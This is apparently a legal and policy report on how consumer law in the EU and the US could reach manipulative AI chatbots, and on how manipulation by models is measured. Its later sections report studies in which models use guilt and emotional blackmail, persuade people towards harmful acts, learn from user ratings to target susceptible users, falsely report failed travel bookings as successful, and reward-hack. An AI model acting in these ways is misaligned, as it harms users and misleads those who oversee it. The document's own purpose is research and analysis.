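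Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) describe the dispute in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*. The authority wanted the bank to leave seven days between the two signatures. The bank considered this disproportionate and offered other commitments, which the authority rejected. In November 2019 the authority found the practice aggressive and fined the bank €4.7 million, stressing that people who ask for loans typically need money quickly. The bank lost in a regional court in 2021 and appealed to the Council of State, which sent five questions to the Court of Justice. The first was whether the law should still treat the average consumer as *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory, given what researchers have learned about how people decide.

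The Court answered that EU law does not assume consumers are perfectly rational. "Reasonably well-informed" refers to what any consumer can be presumed to know, not to details of the particular transaction. A "reasonably observant and circumspect" consumer can still have cognitive biases. But the Court added that a risk of bias does not by itself make a practice unfair, because it must be "duly established" that, in the particular circumstances, the practice affects a reasonably careful person enough to materially distort their behaviour.

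This requirement makes sense because every offer frames a choice somehow, so a rule against any risk of bias would ban nearly all selling. A bias can also operate without changing many decisions. Suppose 40 out of 100 borrowers buy the insurance when they sign both contracts together, and 35 out of 100 similar borrowers buy it when they have a week to think. All of them may be prone to framing, but signing together produced only five extra sales. The authority could not have worked out that number from research showing that people are generally prone to framing.

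The Court also found that the bank's practice was not aggressive as such, because framing does not in itself involve pressure. It could still be misleading if it gave customers the impression that they couldn't have the loan without the insurance. The Court left that question to the Italian judges. According to the blog post *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), it mentioned the borrower's need, the complexity of the contracts, the simultaneous offers and the short time to decide. An authority may order a cooling-off period once it has established that a practice is unfair, if no equally effective measure would restrict the trader less.

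Hinrichs and De Hert think the threshold is rather high and expect national courts to disagree about what "duly established" means. *Who is the average consumer?* argues that judges should not reduce the test to an empirical exercise, because it ultimately depends on how much protection consumers should have. That seems right about how careful we may expect a consumer to be, but whether a practice would change such a person's decision is mostly a question of fact that evidence can help to answer.

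A regulator pursuing the wellbeing company would need to show what the chatbot told users with sore knees, what state they were in, and preferably what similar users did without such replies. Psychological research on guilt would not be enough by itself. Her case would be easier than the Italian authority's in one respect, because a guilt trip, unlike a bundled offer, is a form of pressure. But the Directive defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power over the consumer, and the company would deny that a fitness app has such a position.

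The Directive protects economic decisions, and running on an injured knee is not one. A consumer authority would therefore have to argue that guilt kept people subscribing to the app or using it. The torn ligaments would show why the case matters, but they would not prove that guilt had this effect.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November 2026, would make that argument easier. It would replace the Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, but keep the substance of the rules on misleading and aggressive practices. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and that the new rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

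The proposal states that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a clarification of existing law. Article 10(1) would also forbid traders to design or operate online interfaces in ways "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The word "otherwise" suggests that the drafters regard manipulation as one kind of distortion. It is less clear whether the "interface" includes a sentence that a model writes mid-conversation. The research group DSA Observatory (2026) had asked for a definition of commercial practices that would expressly cover all the influences and interactions a consumer meets online.

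The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), had asked for an updated definition of the average consumer, while the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) had warned that redefining the concept would upend settled principles. The proposal does change the rules on vulnerable consumers. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, they would cover people in circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", as well as those who are vulnerable because of disability, age or credulity. The rules might therefore cover a recently bereaved user, but probably not one who merely feels bad about her body.

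The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would create a separate test for children. Providers of AI companions accessible to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends*). Roeingh asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time. The average-consumer test offers little help, because judges have much more experience with how people read labels than with how months of conversation affect teenagers.

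### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about a product. The agency adopted this wording in 1983, replacing a test of whether a practice had a "tendency and capacity" to mislead. Two commissioners dissented because they feared that the new test would protect consumers less. BBB National Programs, which runs the American advertising industry's self-regulation, considers those fears largely unfounded in retrospect. The FTC does not have to prove actual injury (legal outline from the advertisers' association ANA, 2025) or intent.

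The wellbeing chatbot doesn't fit the deception standard well. "You'll be disappointed in yourself if you stop now" is a prediction about the user's feelings and may well be true. The FTC would need to show that the statement implies something misleading, such as that she can safely keep running, or that the chatbot left out something she needed to know.

A practice can be unfair under Section 5(n) of the FTC Act even if it creates no false belief. The test is whether it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC applied this test to a maker of tractors whose hot fuel could spurt out when someone opened the cap. About a dozen serious burns, one of them fatal, occurred among some 1.3 million tractors. The agency found that the company's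 failure to warn farmers properly was unfair but not deceptive. It was unfair because the injuries were severe enough to make up for their rarity and a warning would have cost little.

A few torn ligaments among many healthy users could satisfy the first part of this test. The second part is the closest to a test of impaired judgement. In its 1980 statement on unfairness, the FTC explained that it normally trusts consumers to protect themselves but acts against practices that obstruct their free decisions. The company would reply that any user can ignore a chatbot, and an investigator would then need evidence that users in pain found it hard to do so.

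For the third part, the company would point to users who sleep better and walk more. But it could provide most of those benefits without guilt trips, so the regulator should ask how much the guilt trips themselves improve users' health.

### Claims on their face and outside evidence

The FTC can often decide what an advertisement means just by reading or watching it. If a company expressly claims that its app prevents injuries, the agency doesn't need a survey to establish what the ad means. It can also judge an implied claim this way if the claim is clear enough. Otherwise, according to the FTC's 1983 policy statement, it requires outside evidence that reasonable consumers would infer the claim, usually surveys, expert testimony or the company's own marketing research. Similarly, the agency can presume only in some circumstances that missing information will lead consumers to false beliefs.

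In *Kraft v. FTC* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected Kraft's argument that the FTC needed a consumer survey to establish what the company's advertisements implied. Kraft had advertised that each of its cheese slices contained five ounces of milk and stressed how much calcium children need. The figure for milk was accurate, but processing removed some of the calcium. The FTC concluded from the advertisements themselves that they implied a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk.

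Companies that sue competitors for false advertising generally face a stricter rule than the FTC does. If the challenged claim is only implied, most federal courts have expected evidence beyond the ad itself that consumers take that claim from it. *Information and Decisionmaking at the Federal Trade Commission* describes this difference and notes that some courts appeared to be moving towards the FTC's approach. Because of the stricter rule, these private lawsuits contain some of the most developed survey evidence in consumer law.

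### How a controlled survey works

In a hypothetical case, the wellbeing company runs an advertisement with the slogan "A coach that knows your body". A competitor complains that the slogan implies the chatbot adapts its advice to injuries, which the chatbot does not do. An expert recruits 600 people who might buy such an app and randomly divides them into two groups of 300. The test group sees the real advertisement, and the control group sees the same advertisement with a neutral slogan, "A coach on your phone". The expert then asks everyone what, if anything, they understood from the advertisement about injuries.

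In the test group, 84 people (28%) answer that the chatbot adapts to injuries. In the control group, 33 people (11%) give the same answer without seeing the slogan. Some of them are guessing, some assume that all fitness apps do this, and some are responding to a hint in the question. People in the test group presumably do the same, so the expert subtracts 11% from 28%. The result, 17%, estimates the share of people who took the message from the slogan itself. With groups of this size, the margin of error from chance alone is about six percentage points either way.

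No statute sets a minimum share of consumers who must be misled. In *Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck* (2002), which concerned an antacid called "Night Time Strength", a federal appeals court accepted 15% as enough. The same court had treated 7.5% as too little in a 1994 case about another antacid. In *Firestone v. FTC* (1973), another appeals court said it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement misled 15%, or even 10%, of buyers. Lawyers commonly treat a net result above 20% as strong and one below 10% as weak. The fitness slogan would probably pass at 17%, though the low end of its margin of error, about 11%, is close to the weak range.

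The net figure depends heavily on the control, which should remove the disputed element and change nothing else. Suppose the company's expert uses the slogan "A coach that understands you" instead, and 22% of the control group believe that the chatbot adapts to injuries. The net figure falls to 6%, but only because the control still conveys part of the disputed message. The competitor's expert could cheat in the other direction by using a control that says the app ignores injuries, which would push the control figure towards zero.

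Even a well-made survey of this kind measures only what people think an advertisement communicates, not whether they buy the product. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court threw out a verdict against the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." largely because Pizza Hut had not shown that the misleading message affected what people bought. Such a survey also does not test whether the advertisement impaired anyone's reasoning, since even a careful reader can take a false message from an ambiguous sentence.

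### A different conversation for every user

These methods work because everyone sees the same advertisement. A chatbot with 100,000 users produces at least 100,000 different conversations, and most of them contain nothing objectionable. An investigator can judge a single reply on its face, as the FTC did with the cheese advertisements, but she learns about only that conversation. She also needs the earlier messages, because a remark about disappointment may be harmless to one user and cruel to another who said last week that she hates her body.

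She could show real transcripts to a test group and the same transcripts without the appeals to guilt to a control group. This would be cheap, and the difference between the groups would still measure the effect of the appeals on readers. But the readers would have no sore knee and would not have spent months confiding in the chatbot. Their answers would show how the replies come across to an outsider, which might satisfy a judge thinking about the average consumer but would reveal little about the pressure on the person who received them.

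Randomly giving actual users different versions of the chatbot, as in the trial of 3,000 volunteers in the first section, measures its effects more accurately. The two-point difference in that trial isn't directly comparable to a 15% survey result. The survey measures how many people received a misleading message, most of whom may do nothing about it, while the trial measures how many actually trained through an injury.

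The percentage also depends on who is counted. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 users mention an injury and receive a guilt-laden reply, and a good comparison shows that these replies misled a net 30% of them, or 600 people, into thinking they could train safely. Those 600 are only 0.6% of all users, so the company would fail the usual survey standards if only the recipients were counted and pass if all users were.

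The regulator has the better argument for counting only users who received the replies. The FTC judges a practice aimed at a particular group by its effect on reasonable members of that group, and the Directive has a similar rule. The chatbot singled out injured users, whether or not anyone planned it, and users who never mentioned an injury could not have been misled in this way. The regulator could give this answer if the company objected that it had not targeted injured users. In the EU, *UPC Magyarország* also supports the regulator, since a practice can be unfair even if it reaches only one customer.

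### Florida's suit and other current cases

Florida is testing how much of this older law applies to a general-purpose chatbot. On 1 June 2026 its attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, partly under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which requires courts to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of falsely marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable. It cites social media posts about managing one's healthcare and advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm, and objects that they do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong.

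To show that ChatGPT is unreliable, the complaint cites an international study of AI assistants, which found errors in about 45% of answers about world events, and a review of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT made some wildly false claims. This is reasonable evidence that chatbots make mistakes, but it doesn't show how often ChatGPT is wrong about crops or medicine, or what consumers understood the advertisements to promise. A court could decide the second question from the advertisements alone, though a controlled survey would make the case stronger.

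The Florida Attorney General also makes an allegation closer to manipulation, that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations lets it simulate a personal connection and reinforce what users tell it, drawing them into further use. The state alleges that OpenAI chose this deliberately in pursuit of growth. It doesn't need to prove intent to establish deception, but intent may matter when it seeks penalties. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation. Under the statute, such penalties apply only to companies that knew or should have known that their conduct was unfair or deceptive.

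The case is still at an early stage. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Later that month the attorney general asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (2026) that the suit probably gives other plaintiffs a strategy they can follow, whether Florida wins or loses.

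Authorities have also investigated companion chatbots. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test and monitor these chatbots. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, mentions a 67-page FTC complaint about companion platforms. When Character.AI's owner went bankrupt, 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect its users' data and safety. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), several states had identified "potential" violations of consumer protection and privacy law. None of these inquiries, complaints or potential violations establishes that a company broke the law.

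### Whether this liability reaches protected speech

American companies can object that a chatbot's replies are speech, which the First Amendment protects. Novelists, preachers and political campaigners all use guilt and flattery, and the government can't punish them for being persuasive. Consumer law avoids this problem with advertisements because the US Supreme Court gives misleading commercial speech no protection. But a chatbot's remark about a user's sore knee doesn't propose a sale, so it may not count as commercial speech. Regulators could also meet political resistance, as they have before. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls that Congress curbed the FTC's powers after the agency proposed limits on advertising sugary food to children in 1978.

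If courts accept this objection, they will probably demand much better evidence. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The Court found that the state's psychological studies showed at most a correlation with small effects, not that the games caused children to behave aggressively. Under that standard, a regulator would need evidence much closer to a randomised trial than to the FTC's reading of a cheese advertisement.

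One reply is that a state can regulate how a company describes and designs a product without punishing any idea. This argument works well for Florida's claims about advertising, which concern ordinary commercial speech, but is more controversial when applied to the conversations themselves. In May 2025, a federal judge hearing a wrongful-death suit against Character.AI declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow suing over a mass shooting at Florida State University argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct.

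The reply is probably weakest for manipulation that involves no falsehood. A regulator who proves that a chatbot gave paying users false safety information can rely on the old rules about misleading statements. If she proves only that it made them feel guilty, she has to explain why guilt caused by a chatbot differs from guilt caused by a novel or a sermon. The best explanation is that the guilt impaired users' judgement about their own injuries, and neither a transcript nor an advertising survey can establish that.

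## Counting manipulative techniques in what models say

Transcripts are the most direct evidence of the techniques a chatbot used. To measure its propensity, or how often it uses these techniques, evaluators collect many replies, label those that contain manipulative cues and report the share. They can do this before launch, without exposing real users to the chatbot.

### From a list of cues to a rate

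Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often the wellbeing chatbot appeals to guilt when users report pain. She first defines an appeal to guilt precisely enough for two people to apply the definition in the same way. For example, "you'll be disappointed in yourself if you stop" counts, but "you told me you wanted to run in May" does not. She then writes several hundred messages from imaginary users with sore knees and sends them to the chatbot. People or a second language model mark each reply that appeals to guilt. If a model marks the replies, people also label a sample so that she can check the model's labels against theirs. Finally, she divides the number of marked replies by the total.

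The measured rate of manipulative techniques can vary because researchers have no agreed list of cues and people notice some cues more readily than others. Shi and colleagues drew up five categories and eleven subcategories of manipulative cues from earlier research and reports of real incidents, then showed 34 people pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral. The participants readily spotted faked authority and intrusions on privacy but often took flattery, politeness and wordiness for normal chatbot behaviour, so untrained labellers would probably undercount those cues.

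The choice of conversations matters at least as much. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), rates of manipulation varied widely with the scenario and the wording of the instructions. The highest rates occurred only when the instructions explicitly permitted manipulation, and companies don't usually give their products such instructions.

### DarkBench and its successors

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of dark pattern. They wrote some of the prompts by hand and generated the rest with language models. Three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) then judged the 9,240 replies. On average, 48% of replies were judged to contain a dark pattern, with rates ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

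Three people also labelled 1,680 of the replies. The last column of the table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, for the judges that agreed with these people least and most. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Category | What the judges looked for | Rate | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the user's meaning when rephrasing or summarising | 79% | 0.42 to 0.56 |
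| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship | 77% | 0.62 to 0.72 |
| Harmful generation | Dangerous content | 55% | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Anthropomorphisation | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person | 35% | 0.64 to 0.75 |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% | 0.44 to 0.49 |
| Sycophancy | Untruthfully reinforcing the user's views | 13% | 0.27 to 0.73 |

The judges matched people best on harmful generation, the category that has least to do with manipulation. A model that writes an essay praising starvation diets on request does something dangerous without manipulating the person who asked. Agreement was much weaker on sneaking, the most common pattern. Simple percentages can hide weak agreement. The Gemini judge agreed with people on 89% of the sycophancy labels, mostly because both found no sycophancy in the many clean replies, but agreement on the positive cases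 was only 35%.

Kran and colleagues chose prompts that invite manipulation, so the 48% doesn't estimate how often these models manipulate people in ordinary use. In the user-retention prompts, for example, a lonely person asks for company, so a warm reply could count as a dark pattern without bypassing anyone's reasoning. Kran and colleagues go too far when they conclude that some companies explicitly designed their models to favour the companies' own products. A model could have learned that preference from its training data, and we can't tell from a rate which explanation is right.

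*DarkBench+*, by Liu, Jing and colleagues, expanded the benchmark to ten categories and 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English, and tested nearly 40 models. One new category, asymmetry abuse, is closer to manipulation than most of the original six. It covers replies that exploit a user's admitted ignorance to steer her towards a choice that benefits the developer or a third party. Models did this in about 18% of cases. The average rate across all categories was 28% in Chinese and 29% in English. The English rates ranged from 12% for Claude Opus 4 to 44% for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

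Most of the drop from 48% to 29% probably comes from changes in the prompts, categories and judges, not from progress in the models. Llama 3 70B appears in both studies, and its rate fell from 61% to 30% in English, although Meta had released the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, before either study. Its rate of anthropomorphisation fell from 60% to zero.

Liu and colleagues also excluded replies in which a model refused to answer on safety grounds. If 100 prompts produce 40 refusals and 15 manipulative replies, the rate is 15% with the refusals counted and 25% without them. Three judge models decided each label by majority vote, and experts checked a sample, but the article's main text doesn't give figures for how well the experts and the models agreed.

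Both benchmarks judge single replies, so they miss pressure that builds during a conversation. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models hold four-turn conversations with a simulated user in 1,000 scenarios. GPT-4o played the user and scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies. Emotional blackmail and encouragement of dependency appeared mainly in the later turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower, although its general ability is similar.

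These scores don't describe purely default behaviour, because each scenario gave the model an objective that the simulated user couldn't see. The judge also scored the model's private reasoning, so some points may reflect cues that no user would have read. When Yue and colleagues instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 to respect users' autonomy, its average score fell by 1.4 points for dependency and 1.0 for emotional blackmail. A deployer's instructions can change these scores considerably, so the regulator should test the wellbeing chatbot with the company's own instructions rather than rely on a score for the underlying model.

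### Obeying an order to persuade

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, introduced the Attempt-to-Persuade evaluation, which counts a model's attempts to persuade. The researchers instruct the model to convince a user of a given statement. GPT-4o plays the sceptical user, and a judge model decides whether each message is an attempt at persuasion. The 600 statements range from "cake is better than pie" to incitements to murder. When told to persuade someone to commit clearly harmful acts, GPT-4o tried in 59 of 100 cases, although it refused every direct request for help with the same acts.

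The judge agreed fairly well with human labellers, matching the majority of three on 84% of messages, with a kappa of 0.66. When Kowal and colleagues gave the same conversations to five different judge models, the attempt rate on the most harmful topics stayed between 56% and 65%. But the judge could not reliably grade the strength of an attempt, and on a 100-point scale it did little better than chance. This is a reason for caution about the 0-to-10 scores in *CogManip*.

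Rates from one release may not hold for the next. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reported that, after FAR.AI told Google about its first results, the latest version of Gemini 2.5 was at least 50 percentage points less likely to attempt persuasion on extreme topics than earlier versions. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the evaluation in February 2026. On the most harmful topics, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had compliance rates close to zero, while Gemini 3 Pro complied about 90% of the time on its low reasoning setting and 25% on its high one. An investigator therefore needs to test the same version and settings that the injured users had.

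All of these rates measure how often models obey an order to persuade. Whoever gives the order intends the influence, and a regulator who found such an order in a company's instructions could use it as evidence of the company's objective. The evaluation also counts rational persuasion, such as a message that gives good evidence that light travels faster than sound.

In the wellbeing case, nobody told the model to manipulate the user. A model that refuses to recruit for terrorists may still make an injured user feel guilty about resting, because encouragement to exercise doesn't look like a harmful topic. Kowal and colleagues accept that following an explicit instruction is different from covert influence that a model develops by itself, but they suspect that the two may be related. A company couldn't use a low score on this test to show that its chatbot doesn't manipulate its users.

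### Training a model on users' approval

Carroll and colleagues argued in 2023 that training on people's approval could teach a model to manipulate without anyone intending it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this argument. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and never told it to manipulate anyone. Other language models played users who asked for help and rated the replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations.

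Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent. In another scenario, it was supposed to book travel, but the booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that they would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from background details, without needing a description that called them gullible. It encouraged their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

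An audit based on a random sample can miss this kind of targeting. Suppose the wellbeing chatbot uses guilt in half of its conversations with a susceptible 2% of users, and never with anyone else. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about ten cases, a rate of 1%. A test that imitated the susceptible users would find a rate of 50%.

Standard safety tests did no better, since the trained models often scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data to the training improved these scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. When Williams and colleagues filtered out conversations that a judge model flagged as harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking at all. A company that cites its filter as an appropriate preventive measure should therefore have to show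 how the model behaved after it added the filter.

The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers built the approval of bad advice into their simulated users. The experiment shows what a model can learn if some users reward such advice, but not how many real users do. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) later adapted three of the scenarios and trained 11 models with a different method. Larger models exploited susceptible users less in the therapy scenario but more in the scenarios about risky behaviour and political questions. Safety benchmarks did not predict which models would turn harmful, except that sycophancy scores helped in the scenario about risky behaviour. The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models behind leading chatbots.

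Companies have also reported on training with real users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers at Meta trained a model partly on how likely users were to give a reply a "Love" reaction. These reactions rose by 28% in live tests, but the training also led to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to encourage. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chatbots in commercial use, reports that people tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers decided not to train directly on predictions of users' reactions and used them only to help rank candidate replies.

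The two reports show that the incentive exists outside simulations and that developers know about it, which is relevant to what the wellbeing company could have foreseen. Neither report shows that a chatbot manipulated its users.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge model can be right about most replies and still be wrong about half of those it flags. Suppose 5% of the wellbeing chatbot's replies contain an appeal to guilt, and the judge flags 90% of these (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the rest (its specificity). In 1,000 replies, it flags 45 of the 50 that appeal to guilt and about 47 of the 950 that don't. Roughly half of the flags are therefore false, and the reported rate is about 9%, nearly double the true rate.

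Manipulative replies are rare, with 19 clean replies for every manipulative one, so even a small error rate on the clean replies produces as many false flags as correct ones. With this judge, the reported rate is too high when the true rate is below a third and too low when it is above a third.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

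true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.0425 ÷ 0.85, or 5%.

The evaluator has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from replies that people have labelled, and small errors in these estimates can greatly change the corrected rate when the cue is rare. Suppose people label 200 replies as clean and the judge passes 190 of them. Its real specificity could plausibly be between 92% and 98%, which would put the corrected rate between about 1.5% and 8%, even if the evaluator knew the sensitivity exactly. With 2,000 clean replies, the range would narrow to about 4% to 6%. A company's lawyers should therefore ask first how many replies people labelled.

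Comparisons between products need even more care. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that applying the same correction to two models is unreliable if the judge is more accurate on one model's replies than on the other's. Judges may also favour models from their own family. In *DarkBench*, the Gemini judge found less brand bias in Gemini models than the other two judges did. A regulator who wants to say that one company's chatbot manipulates users more than a competitor's should have people label replies from both.

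The correction fixes the rate but doesn't identify which flags are false, so people need to read any reply before the regulator quotes it in a decision. The judge still saves them a lot of work, because they can read about 92 flagged replies instead of 1,000, though they will miss five of the 50 real cases. Human judgment isn't a perfect standard either. The labellers in the Attempt-to-Persuade study agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.57), and deciding whether a message is manipulative is probably harder than deciding whether it tries to persuade.

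### Whether the flagged replies moved anyone

Even an accurate count of manipulative cues does not establish whether users changed their minds, and Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of cues did not consistently predict whether they did. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether one can tell from a transcript that a user's mind changed. They had 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some groups, the researchers gave the model a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on AI. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

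The researchers then applied detection methods from four earlier studies to every transcript. Nearly all of the scores were unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved. The one exception was a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was. Its correlation with the size of the change was only 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Shen and colleagues also gave four models the transcripts and each participant's starting belief, and asked them to predict the final belief. This worked better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46, but the typical error was still 20 to 22 points. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would have been almost as accurate. Adding information about participants' backgrounds and personalities barely improved the predictions. An investigator couldn't use such a prediction to show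 how a conversation affected a particular user.

*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found a closer connection between technique and effect. Stronger manipulative framing was associated with greater behavioural susceptibility, especially when the model appealed to authority or emotion, and some of the effect remained a week later. The two results are compatible, because emotional pressure may make people more likely to comply on average even if the labels on a transcript poorly predict how much that conversation changed someone's beliefs. The studies also measured different outcomes, and compliance is closer to what matters in the wellbeing case.

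For a regulator in that case, the most useful count would compare replies to two sets of test messages that differ only in whether the user mentions pain. Suppose that, after correction for the judge's errors, the chatbot uses guilt in 30% of replies to users who mention sore knees and 1% of replies to users who don't. This would be strong evidence that the chatbot uses a manipulative technique, and the company could hardly call the behaviour "merely incidental". The regulator could get this evidence before launch, without anyone being hurt. But she would still need evidence about people to show that the replies are likely to distort their decisions, because the rate would be 30% even if every injured user ignored the chatbot and rested.

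## Experiments in which the model is told to persuade

Researchers have to test a chatbot on people to find out whether its replies change what people do. In most of the large experiments so far, they also told the model what to persuade people of. These experiments can show how much influence a model has when somebody wants it to persuade. They differ from the case of the wellbeing chatbot, which nobody told to keep injured people running.

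### The standard design

A participant rates a belief, such as her support for a new railway, from 0 to 100. Researchers randomly assign her either to talk to the persuasive model or to join a control group, and afterwards she rates the belief again. They compare the final ratings of the two groups, usually adjusting for the initial ratings. In some studies they contact participants again weeks or months later to see how much of the difference remains.

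The experiment needs a control group because ratings change even without persuasion. Suppose average support starts at 40 in both groups and ends at 52 among people who talked to the model and 43 among people who didn't. The model's effect is 9 points, not 12, because support would have risen 3 points anyway.

### Nine studies at Google DeepMind

Akbulut and colleagues ran the experiments that come closest to testing manipulation. These were nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India), with 10,101 participants in total. About a third read six information cards slanted towards one option. The rest chatted with the model for at least five exchanges.

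In both chat groups, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as steering the participant towards the riskier of two investment funds. In the "explicit steering" group, they also told it to use particular manipulative cues. In the "non-explicit steering" group, they didn't mention cues and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.

Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if a participant who was neutral or already leaned towards the promoted option moved at least half of the remaining distance towards full support, for example from 60 to 80. They counted it as reversed if the participant started on the other side and crossed the midpoint. Participants could then act on their views with small sums, either by giving up part of a bonus to support a campaign group or try a supplement, or by staking an extra dollar or pound on their investment plan. The researchers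 had invented the groups, the funds and the supplements.

The table gives the share of participants with each outcome. The figures in brackets are odds ratios compared with the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Policy: belief reversed | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
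| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Finance: belief reversed | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Finance: staked money | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: belief reversed | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

An odds ratio compares odds, which are the number of people who did something divided by the number who didn't. In finance, the cards strengthened the beliefs of 99 people and failed to strengthen those of 489, so the odds were 0.20. The explicitly steered model strengthened the beliefs of 316 people and failed with 328, so the odds were 0.96, or 4.76 times as high. But the share of people whose beliefs grew stronger was 17% with the cards and 49% with the model, which is slightly less than three times as high, so a regulator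 would be wrong to write that the model made this "almost five times as likely."

The effects on money were much weaker than on beliefs. They were statistically significant only in finance, where participants staked the money on the allocation they had just chosen, which wasn't necessarily the one the model favoured. The result may reflect confidence in a plan as much as willingness to follow the model. In the policy studies, more people were willing to sign a petition after talking to either version of the model (39% to 40%, compared with 34% with the cards).

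### Whether the manipulative cues made the difference

In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, a judge model found manipulative cues in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and 8.8% without it. But the two versions of the model differed reliably on only three of the twelve outcomes tested: strengthened beliefs in finance, and both kinds of belief change in health.

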